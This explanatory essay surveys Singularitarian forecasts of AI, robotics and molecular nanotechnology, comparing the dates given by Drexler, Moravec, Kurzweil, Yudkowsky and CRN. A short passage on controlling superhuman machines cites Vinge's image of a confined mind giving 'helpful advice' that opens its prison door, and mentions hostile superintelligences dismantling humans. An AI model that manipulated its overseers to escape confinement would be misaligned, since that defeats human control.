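# Singularitarian forecasts of robotics and molecular nanotechnology, and the case for preparing early

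## Who are the Singularitarians, and what do they mean by robotics and nanotechnology?

Singularitarians are people who expect a technological Singularity, think it could go very well or very badly for humanity, and want to influence the outcome. The Singularity is a predicted period when technological change becomes too fast to foresee, usually because an intelligence greater than any human's is driving it. The label dates from the 1990s and spread through a handful of Internet mailing lists, mostly among transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits. Besides artificial intelligence (AI), Singularitarians often forecast capable robots and machines that would build products atom by atom. The usual names for these, "robotics" and "nanotechnology", each have a second meaning, which causes a good deal of confusion.

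### The Singularity, from Good to Kurzweil

The core argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

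Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its usual name and proposed more ways it could happen. Computers, or large networks together with their users, might become superhumanly intelligent. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would surpass us by a similar margin, and our present models of the world would stop working.

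Stanislaw Ulam recalled that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had already spoken in the 1950s of accelerating progress "approaching some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, and insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity. Without it, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". On that view, cheap robots or atom-by-atom manufacturing would not amount to a Singularity, however much they changed the economy.

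In *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity less sharply, as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. His definition centers on acceleration, and superhuman intelligence emerges as part of that process as people merge with their machines.

### Who counts as a Singularitarian

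According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, Mark Plus coined the term "Singularitarian" and Eliezer Yudkowsky later made its meaning more specific. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist whose nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, began work in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The earlier definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) instead defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". He roughly scored people's commitment at 25% for helping when a chance turns up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them.

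Yudkowsky's definition set two further conditions. The Singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology, which excluded anyone expecting a religious apocalypse, and it had to be for everyone. Someone who thinks the first person to upload their mind into a computer will "win all the marbles", and who wants to be that person, is pursuing a Singularity but is not a Singularitarian. The second condition required a willingness to share whatever fate the rest of humanity meets, but not altruism.

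Kurzweil's definition is much less demanding. He uses "singularitarian" for someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life. Someone who finds Kurzweil's charts convincing and rethinks a retirement plan as a result would meet this definition but not Yudkowsky's. Because "understands" implies that the idea is true, a well-informed sceptic presumably does not qualify.

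Some writers have since applied the word to anyone who predicts a Singularity, as the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, notes. Gordon Worley had ruled out that usage early on, writing in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0* that a person can expect the Singularity without being a Singularitarian. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a more recent self-described singularitarian bases the position on beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human. These beliefs are that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would change human existence fundamentally, and would be hard to control, with some outcomes deeply harmful and others profoundly good. This account stresses danger more than the early texts did, though Yudkowsky conceded in 2000 that superintelligences with no fondness for humanity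 might break people up into "spare atoms".

### Transhumanists and nanotechnology advocates

Transhumanism is a broader category than Singularitarianism. A transhumanist may want longer life, a better memory or a different body for its own sake, without holding any view about a Singularity. Worley described Singularitarians as an outgrowth of the transhumanist community who differed mainly in what they chose to work on. They would develop only the technologies that led to the Singularity and leave everything else until afterwards, when it would be either easy or pointless.

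Nanotechnology advocates formed another group with its own institutions. The engineer Eric Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for atom-by-atom manufacturing, but is no longer associated with the institute. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in 2002 to study the policy problems such manufacturing would raise. CRN's concerns about economic disruption and arms races did not depend on anyone building a superhuman mind.

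Many people belonged to more than one of these circles. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword to Drexler's first book. Kurzweil thanked the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the transhumanist philosopher Max More for checking his manuscript. But they disagreed on important questions, such as whether people could use superhuman machines safely. Drexler thought they could, by binding the machines with rules or confining them physically. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to open the door.

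The sharpest split was over nanotechnology. Foresight wanted to guide it towards good uses. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) named AI as the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He planned to build a self-improving AI before anyone could fight a war with molecular machines. Someone could therefore accept all of Drexler's technical claims and still conclude that the urgent work was in AI.

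### Two words with double meanings

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and governments generally use "nanotechnology" for any work on materials and devices of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A chemist who makes a stain-resistant coating from particles 50 nanometres across is doing nanotechnology in this sense, even without positioning individual atoms. "Nanoscale technology" is a clearer name for this broader category.

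In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler used "nanotechnology" in a far narrower sense, as a synonym for "molecular technology", a future technology that would handle atoms individually. He contrasted this with "bulk technology", which handles atoms in "unruly herds" whether the product is a flint axe or a silicon chip. Fourmilab's review of a later Drexler book points out that a Japanese paper had used "nano-technology" in 1974 with an entirely different meaning. Drexler's version is usually called molecular nanotechnology, and it refers to the proposed use of machines to build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly. It is also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing, though some writers keep the last term for Drexler's later and more technical proposals.

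Under a workable test from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that looked into the subject, a technology counts as atomically precise manufacturing only if it allows programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see. Carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and scanning tunnelling microscopes all count as nanotechnology in the official sense, but none of them meets this test. Growth in nanotechnology patents or budgets is therefore weak evidence that Drexler's machines are getting closer.

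Kurzweil used "robotics" mainly to mean strong AI, which is machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence across the board. Most readers take the word to mean physical machines that move and handle things. He grouped three overlapping revolutions under the initials GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and headed the third "Robotics: Strong AI". He discusses expert systems, neural networks, genetic algorithms and chess programs under that heading, and "Manufacturing and Robotics" is just one item in a list of existing applications. A forecast about the R in GNR is therefore mostly about software, and progress on physical tasks such as folding laundry neither confirms nor refutes it.

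The two vocabularies also overlap, since nanotechnology writers call their own machines robots. The magazine that published Drexler (2001), *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, promised in the subtitle that "the tiniest robots" would revolutionize manufacturing. A "robot" in this literature may be a humanoid in a warehouse, a mind in a data centre, or an arm a few millionths of a centimetre long.

### From Feynman's small hands to Drexler's assemblers

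The proposal to build with individual atoms began with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, described a way to build at smaller and smaller scales, using the remote-controlled hands with which nuclear workers handle radioactive material. An operator would use a full-size pair to build hands and tools at a quarter of the scale, then use those to build a set a quarter of that size. Six such steps would shrink the hands to about one four-thousandth of their original size. If each pair made ten copies at each step, all working in parallel, the operator would finish with a million pairs.

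Feynman calculated that a billion lathes at that scale would use less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe, so the materials would cost next to nothing. He admitted that building such small machines would be "a very long and very difficult program". Errors would grow as the machines got smaller, so workers would have to restore precision at every stage, and very small parts would stick to one another. He also asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, within the limits of chemical stability, and he saw nothing in the laws of physics against it. In his plan, people would control each generation of mechanical hands as it made a smaller one, and he did not propose a machine that copies itself.

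Drexler started from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read instructions from a strand of RNA and link small molecules called amino acids into a protein in the specified order. Drexler treated ribosomes as proof that molecular machines can be programmed to build complex molecules. Engineers would first learn to design proteins, then use protein machines to build tougher machines out of ceramic, metal or diamond. Some of these second-generation machines would be assemblers, devices that bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern, a few at a time, at chosen points on a workpiece. Drexler wrote that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist.

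An assembler would work by mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. In ordinary chemistry, molecules move about in a liquid and react wherever they happen to meet. If a molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, a chemist has no general way to remove one particular atom and attach something in its place. An assembler would hold the molecule still and press the reactive part against the right spot. As Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it could also supply the energy by physical force when the reaction would not otherwise happen. The book repeats Drexler's 1991 comparison with the factory robots of the 1980s, in which the assembler is a computer-controlled arm and each of its tools is like a single-shot stapler that fixes a few atoms to the workpiece.

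Drexler's best-known illustration of how machines this small would make something large is a rocket engine that grows in a vat. Workers flood the vat with a milky fluid full of assemblers. A "seed" computer fixed to the base plate sends them the plan, and they link up into a scaffold in the shape of the engine. Pumps then bring in fuel and raw material, and the assemblers lay down diamond fibre where the engine needs strength and aluminium oxide where it must resist heat. In under a day, the assemblers finish an engine with over 90% less mass than a metal one.

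Later proposals largely replaced the swarm of floating machines with a nanofactory, a desktop-scale factory in which vast numbers of molecular machines stay fixed in place and pass parts along to be joined into larger parts. Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit had already asked readers to picture an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, and then to shrink it, in the Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, the opening chapter of their popular 1991 book. Chemists and physicists have disputed for decades whether either design could work.

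### Why self-copying would matter

Since an assembler could build almost anything its owner could design, it could build another assembler. Freitas and Merkle's book describes a replicating device of about a billion atoms, with arms that each handle about a million atoms per second. It could copy itself in under 15 minutes, and the copy would then start building another. At four doublings an hour, one device would become about 1.1 trillion after ten hours, or forty doublings. The devices would float in a special chemical bath that supplies their fuel and parts, so the bath would limit their growth.

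No existing factory can copy itself. Doubling a country's car output takes builders, machine tools, trained workers and usually several years. If production machinery could copy itself without labour, the first unit might cost billions and the trillionth almost nothing. The price of a product would then cover only raw material, energy and the design. Drexler expected assemblers to make solar collectors for their energy and "disassemblers", machines that take matter apart, to turn rock into feedstock. That would make energy and raw material cheaper too.

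The military argument follows from the economic one. A country that rearms today must first expand its industry, which its rivals can usually see. Self-copying production would remove most of that delay, and the same equipment could switch from making rocket engines to making missiles within a day. Drexler listed warfare among the activities that depend on how well people can arrange atoms, and wrote that with assemblers "we will be able to remake our world or destroy it".

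Another fear was grey goo, an accident in which self-copying machines spread out of control, consuming their surroundings to make more of themselves. Not all Singularitarians ranked this risk highly. Worley thought any serious project could easily prevent it and worried far more about a hostile AI, while Yudkowsky based his deadline for AI on the prospect of deliberate war. The nanofactory design reduces the risk of grey goo because its machines are fixed to a frame and cannot drift away. It does much less to reduce the risk of war, because nanofactories can still double in number if each can make the parts for another.

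## What dates have they given?

Most of these writers expected molecular nanotechnology ten to thirty years after they wrote. Their dates for machines with human or superhuman minds varied more, from about a decade to half a century ahead. Kurzweil has kept the same two headline dates for over twenty years. CRN, the nanotechnology policy group, pushed its dates back by about five years within five years of its founding.

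### What counts as arrival

The dates are hard to compare because the writers often had different events in mind. "Nanotechnology by 2015" could refer to a first laboratory demonstration, which might be a crude device that builds one tiny part by mechanosynthesis. It could also refer to a working nanofactory that makes large, useful products, or to the wide use of nanofactories by ordinary firms or households that own them.

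Some advocates thought the distinction between the first assembler and the first nanofactory would hardly matter, because they expected one to follow the other quickly. Chris Phoenix, CRN's director of research, argued in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, the FAS Public Interest Report (2003), that engineers could design a nanofactory before anyone had built an assembler. They would work with standard "nanoblocks", each big enough to hold a computer or a motor, instead of with individual atoms. He thought building and debugging the factory might then take a few months, so a working nanofactory could follow the first assembler in well under a year. The science historian James Burke predicted in 2013, as the Foresight Institute later reported, that distribution of "nano-fabricator" kits would begin in 2040 and that everyone would own one by 2042, since each could copy itself.

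J. Storrs Hall, another nanotechnology writer, seems to have expected a longer interval. In an essay for the Foresight Institute from around 2010, Hall stressed how much engineering a safe and reliable product would need, and hoped that AI engineers would shorten that stage. If Hall is right, knowing the date of the first demonstration would do little to help us predict when the economy would change.

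### Nanotechnology in ten or twenty years

Drexler's earliest estimates were loose. The roboticist Hans Moravec, reviewing *Engines of Creation* for MIT's *Technology Review*, understood Drexler to expect the main developments in under fifty years, and agreed. COMPUTE!'s *Editor's Notes* (1987) reported that Drexler expected "the Breakthrough" in 20 years, "give or take a decade or two", which taken literally means any time from 1987 to 2027.

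Drexler's dates in the 1990s were narrower. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book by Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, sketches scenarios in which capable early assemblers appear in perhaps ten to twenty years. The scenarios were aids to planning, so scoring them as predictions would be unfair. The encyclopedia entry *Kim Eric Drexler* gives 1992 as the year he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Al Gore asked him there what to expect by 2010 if the field got the kind of support biotechnology had received. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would advance. His usual answer was that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications.

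In a 1993 *Wired* feature, archived in Elon University's collection of predictions, Drexler wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to molecular-sized devices around 2015, when a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. This forecast was about computer components, not factories. Yudkowsky reports that by 1995 *Wired* was quoting Drexler as predicting nanotechnology itself in 2015.

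In 1994 Drexler also gave two estimates, both of which he called conservative. He advised people counting on the benefits to plan on 20 years, and people worried that a competitor would get there first to plan on 10. This is sensible, because it is safer to assume a late date when relying on a technology and an early one when preparing for a threat, but it means that a "conservative" date in this literature may be an early one.

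Freitas and Merkle wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that designing an assembler and building early prototypes could plausibly take one to two decades. They reported that most estimates ranged from one to four decades, and that a minority of knowledgeable observers expected longer.

Yudkowsky, unlike the others, gave odds. He started from Drexler's date of 2015, factored in other expert guesses, and adjusted for what had happened since 1995. He put the chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 at 95%, and between 2007 and 2015 at 65%, with a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments. Since he based these figures partly on Drexler's, the agreement between the two men is weaker evidence than it looks.

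### Robots and superhuman minds

Moravec gave the most detailed schedule for physical robots. His book *Mind Children* (1988) expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, divided the path into four generations of "universal robots" and estimated the computing power each would carry, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS):

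- **2000–2010, 1,000 MIPS.** Human-sized, general-purpose machines with roughly the brainpower of a reptile would start work in factories, warehouses and offices, and later in some homes. They would repeat their errors until someone reprogrammed them.
- **2010–2020, 30,000 MIPS.** Robots at the level of a mammal would learn on the job by trial and error. Making them might become the largest industry on Earth.
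- **2020–2030, 1,000,000 MIPS.** Robots at the level of a primate would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it, and the more advanced ones could learn a job by watching someone do it.
- **2030–2040, 3,000,000 MIPS.** Robots with human-level competence would understand language, reason about the world, and accept goals as general as "earn a living".

Moravec's *Robot* (1999) kept the same sequence but gave arrival dates of 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040, the end of each decade given earlier.

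In 1993, Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes besides AI, so his forecast could come true in more ways than Moravec's.

Yudkowsky's best guess was 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading a human mind into a computer. He set a target of 2005 to 2010 for his own AI project because he considered that the probable deadline for beating nanotechnology, but he wrote that it was not the most likely date.

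Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, when he expects AI to match human intelligence. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* column, traces this forecast to 1999, when Kurzweil tied general AI to machines capable of a trillion operations per second. In his 2005 book, he put the Singularity at around 2045.

### How CRN moved its dates

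CRN relied on its dates more than anyone else here. In one of the founding statements it published in early 2003, it called the situation urgent because nanofactories might arrive within a decade. In its original timeline, CRN said that molecular manufacturing might become a reality by 2010, likely would by 2015, and "almost certainly will by 2020".

Treder (2005), in *A Time to Prepare*, repeated all three years. The forecast assumed that the theory worked, and Treder added that no one had yet found a problem with it. In an April 2005 post on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, CRN wrote that development was likely within ten years and warned that "we don't have much time". Treder (2006), in *Predicting the Future*, still stood by 2015 and 2020 and claimed "solid grounds" for them, but advised readers to trust predictions less the further ahead they reached.

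By February 2008 the dates had changed. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, wrote that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010 to 2015, "more plausibly" would by 2015 to 2020, and almost certainly would by 2020 to 2025. He described this as a shift of about five years. The original dates had been 7, 12 and 17 years away in early 2003, and the later ends of the new ranges were also 7, 12 and 17 years away in early 2008, so on that measure the technology was no closer. CRN had not quite given up its old dates, because each new range began at the corresponding old date.

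Treder acknowledged that unless CRN could show that the technology was coming soon, its other positions might be of only academic interest. He was encouraged that mainstream scientists' estimates had, by his account, moved from "never" to the end of the century, then to 2050, and then to perhaps 2030. He named no scientists or surveys, so the claim is hard to check. Some mainstream dates were also for a different technology. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* forecast "molecular nanosystems" after 2015–2020, but it used the term for mixed networks of molecules and larger molecular structures, a much looser category than a factory that can copy itself.

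Phoenix's own forecasts left far more room for delay than CRN's. In *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, written a few months before CRN was founded, Phoenix (2002) judged that a self-copying manufacturing system might appear in under ten years, likely would in fifteen, and almost certainly would within thirty, or by 2032. In the 2003 newsletter article, he wrote that there was "very little doubt" it would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. CRN's near-certain date was 2020, twelve or thirteen years earlier. The earliest dates roughly agree, but CRN's forecast would have given an official a much firmer deadline.

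### Forecasts with conditions attached

Phoenix argued in a 2002 essay that no one could give a sensible timeline for an assembler, because the date depended more on politics than on technology. A government that spent a few billion dollars and put 10,000 or more researchers to work on many solutions in parallel might have one in five to eight years. A private company would wait until a $100 million project looked reasonably sure to succeed in under three years. Phoenix guessed that the supporting technologies would take ten years to reach that point, a figure he admitted pulling "out of the air", and that making a convincing business case would take another five. Sceptics could delay an assembler by decades if they convinced the wrong people, though by then building one might be easy enough for a PhD thesis.

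Hall reasoned similarly but arrived at a later date. He thought a major, well-funded effort along many paths at once might produce limited laboratory prototypes in a decade, but he did not expect anyone to mount one, so 2030 or even 2040 was a better estimate. He asked how soon a Moon landing would have come without the Apollo programme. He was more hopeful about AI. He guessed, in what he called "blatantly a speculation", that researchers would find the missing trick, how to make a mind extend itself, within the next decade, and that robots of the 2020s would learn new tasks the way humans do.

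Yudkowsky gave dates of 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. He labelled them "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning that each assumed progress at the current pace and no help from the other technologies on his list. The AI date assumed no nanocomputers, and the uploading date assumed no molecular nanotechnology. It would therefore be a mistake to read the dates as a sequence, since the early arrival of one technology could bring the others forward.

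A conditional forecast is more informative than a bare date because it includes the conditions the date depends on. It's also harder to prove wrong, because if no government pays for a crash programme, nobody finds out whether five to eight years was realistic.

A few people preferred not to give a date. The Foresight Institute recalls a general reluctance to make predictions during its first decade. CRN was confident about molecular manufacturing but declined to say how soon human-level AI would arrive, "if ever", saying its staff were not experts. It was responding to Doug Lenat, who built the common-sense database Cyc and had just told *New Scientist* that a singularity would come in less than ten years.

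### Which dates moved and which stayed fixed

Kurzweil is the clearest case of a forecaster who has not changed his dates. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again placed the Singularity around 2045 and wrote that "we have kept on schedule". The book's jacket repeats the 2029 date for human-level AI. In September 2026, the Hungarian news item *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu) reported that he still held to his decades-old forecast of 2029 and that the Singularity was less than two decades away.

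His nanotechnology dates have been less stable. According to the Foresight Institute, Kurzweil in 2005 named 2025 as the most likely year for the debut of advanced nanotechnology, with medical nanorobots among the first applications. He expected manufacturing based on it to be in wide use by the late 2020s. According to a review in Nautilus, his 2024 book puts mastery of atom-by-atom placement in the 2030s and medical nanobots within a decade after that. That is a delay of at least five years. He did not move the Singularity date, so his schedule now leaves less time between the two, even though he expects nanotechnology to make the final step possible by linking human brains to virtual neurons in the cloud.

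Kurzweil's date for "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life for every year that passes, may also have slipped recently. According to the Nautilus review, he expects it by 2030, whereas Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, gives Kurzweil's latest estimate as perhaps 2032.

In 2018, James Lewis of the Foresight Institute looked back at Drexler's 1994 estimates and wondered whether atomically precise manufacturing "always appears to be about 20 years in the future". Much of the record fits that pattern. Drexler's central estimate was 20 years in 1987 and again in 1995, Kurzweil's was 20 years in 2005, and Hall's was 20 to 30 years around 2010. CRN gave nearer dates, as does Kurzweil's 2024 book.

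### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts in order. "Years ahead" is the number of years from the year of the statement to the predicted date. "Via" marks a forecast taken from someone else's report of it.

| Author | Year | Technology or event | Date given | Years ahead | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, via COMPUTE! | 1987 | "The Breakthrough" in molecular engineering and AI | About 2007 | 20 | Give or take 10–20 years |
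| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence in common use | By 2038 | 50 | Personal belief |
| Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit | 1991 | Early assemblers (scenario) | 2001–2011 | 10–20 | "Perhaps" |
| Drexler | 1992 | Large-scale applications of nanotechnology | About 2007 | 15 | "Would not be surprising" |
| Moravec | 1993 | Four robot generations | 2000–10, 2010–20, 2020–30, 2030–40 | 7 to 47 | None |
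| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | 12–37 | Surprised if outside the range |
| Drexler, via Elon University | 1993 | Molecular-scale computer devices | About 2015 | 22 | Trends "point to" it |
| Drexler, via Foresight Institute | 1994 | Nanotechnology | 2004 for threats, 2014 for benefits | 10, 20 | Both "conservative" |
| Drexler, via Yudkowsky | 1995 | Nanotechnology | 2015 | 20 | None |
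| Kurzweil, via Orf | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 30 | None |
| Moravec | 1999 | Four robot generations | 2010, 2020, 2030, 2040 | 11 to 41 | None |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier | 10 or less | 50% |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Human-level AI | 2020 | 20 | Best guess |
| Phoenix | 2002 | First self-copying assembler system | 2012, 2017, 2032 | 10, 15, 30 | May, likely, almost certainly |
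| Phoenix, in the FAS Public Interest Report | 2003 | Molecular manufacturing | 2013, 2033 | 10, 30 | May, "very little doubt" |
| CRN, via Treder | 2003 | Molecular manufacturing | 2010, 2015, 2020 | 7, 12, 17 | Might, likely, almost certainly |
| Freitas and Merkle | 2004 | Assembler design and early prototypes | 2014–2024 | 10–20 | "Plausible" |
| Kurzweil, via Foresight Institute | 2005 | Debut of advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | 20 | Most likely year |
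| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | About 2045 | 40 | None |
| Treder, for CRN | 2008 | Molecular manufacturing | 2010–15, 2015–20, 2020–25 | 2–7, 7–12, 12–17 | Might, more plausibly, almost certainly |
| Hall, for the Foresight Institute | About 2010 | Limited laboratory prototypes | 2030 or 2040 | 20–30 | "Better estimate" without major funding |
| Hall, for the Foresight Institute | About 2010 | Robots that learn as humans do | 2020s | 10–20 | Speculation |
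| Kurzweil, via Nautilus | 2024 | Atom-by-atom placement | 2030s | 6–15 | None |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | The Singularity | About 2045 | 21 | "On schedule" |
| Kurzweil, via itmania.hu | 2026 | Human-level AI and the Singularity | 2029, 2045 | 3, 19 | Still holds to both |

Only Yudkowsky attached percentages to a date. "Likely" can mean anything from just over 50% to 90%, so CRN could have defended "likely by 2015" whatever happened. CRN and Phoenix both used "almost certainly", which covers a much narrower range.

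## How do they get from computing trends to dates?

Most of the dates for thinking machines come from one of two calculations. Moravec estimated how much computing a human brain does, then asked when an affordable computer would match it. Kurzweil argued that technology improves exponentially, and extended the curve. He did the same with the size of machines to get a date for nanotechnology.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

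Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand its job fairly well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work, so it offers a way to convert nerve tissue into computing power. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image.
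2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the shakiest, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. The same paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons rather than volume would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, giving 1 million MIPS instead of 100 million. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes a later version that compares weights. The brain is 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing circuitry, and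 Moravec rounded the result up to the same 100 million MIPS.

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The first used IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. The estimate is consistent with this if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called that plausible but had not measured it separately, so the check adds little. The second used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers usually have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so the two estimates agree, though the one-byte figure is also a guess.

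He also said the number applied only to very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Each neuron gets only 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

Moravec's estimate grew over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he counted the brain's switching operations and got about 1 trillion a second. AI researchers, whose computers were a million times slower, considered this horribly pessimistic. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs. In the mid-1980s Moravec switched to the retina method, scaled up by neuron count and got 10 trillion (he must have used a larger ratio than his 1998 figures imply). In the 1990s he scaled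 by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he also raised his figure for the human-level generation of robots from 3 million MIPS to 30 million, but he kept its dates.

### From computing power to a year

By this measure, the best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of a human brain. Moravec did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when human workers were plentiful and cost less. He therefore estimated when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000, by extending a chart of 150 calculators and computers built since 1900. The computing power a dollar could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s.

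The date depends heavily on which of those rates continues. AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, so they needed 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Yearly doubling would reach that level in about 2016, doubling every 18 months in 2024, and doubling every two years in 2033. Moravec's estimate, the 2020s, falls between the earliest and latest of these dates.

Even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the date fairly little. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, the date slips by seven years at yearly doubling, or by 13 years at the slower post-war rate. This is partly why Moravec could raise his requirement tenfold between the 1980s and the 1990s and still reach a date of around 2030. Computing costs had also started to fall faster.

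These trends matter only if faster computers lead to better robots, and Moravec argued that they had done so repeatedly. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track a patch of grey, and at 100 MIPS it could keep a van on the road. Programs for reading print and recognising speech improved in the same way. He blamed AI's slow progress from 1960 to 1990 on its computers, which stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. This is good evidence that weak hardware had held the field back, but weaker evidence that powerful hardware would be enough, since researchers still had to write or train every one of those programs.

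### Moravec's paradox

Moravec also observed that tasks people find hard, such as chess, turned out to be fairly easy for computers, while seeing and handling objects, which any toddler can do, turned out to be very hard. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, is better known than his forecast and complicates it.

Moravec had watched computers do better at reasoning than at seeing and handling objects. By the mid-1960s programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to cameras and robot arms, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. In 1994 he noted that Carnegie Mellon University had built two computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, yet no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person.

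His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly, but nobody noticed until there were machines to compare them with. In 1998 Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century.

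Progress in reasoning is therefore a poor guide to progress in handling objects. Seeing a computer win at chess or prove a theorem does little to help a forecaster predict when a robot will be able to clear a table.

The paradox also shows that a robot needs things that instructions per second don't measure, such as hands, a sense of touch, and a great deal of experience of how objects behave. In 1993 Moravec expected that robots would need thousands of learned models of basic physical interactions, and that people would probably have to supervise a large effort to collect the data. A faster processor helps a robot learn from this data, but people still have to collect it.

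### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2003) makes a much broader argument in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, written for a committee of the US House of Representatives. He calls it the law of accelerating returns. He argues that progress speeds up because each generation of technology provides tools for building the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which speeds up progress further.

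He believed that most forecasters miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. His favourite example was the human genome. In the mid-1980s biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, so they thought a plan to finish in 15 years was absurd, but the project finished slightly early.

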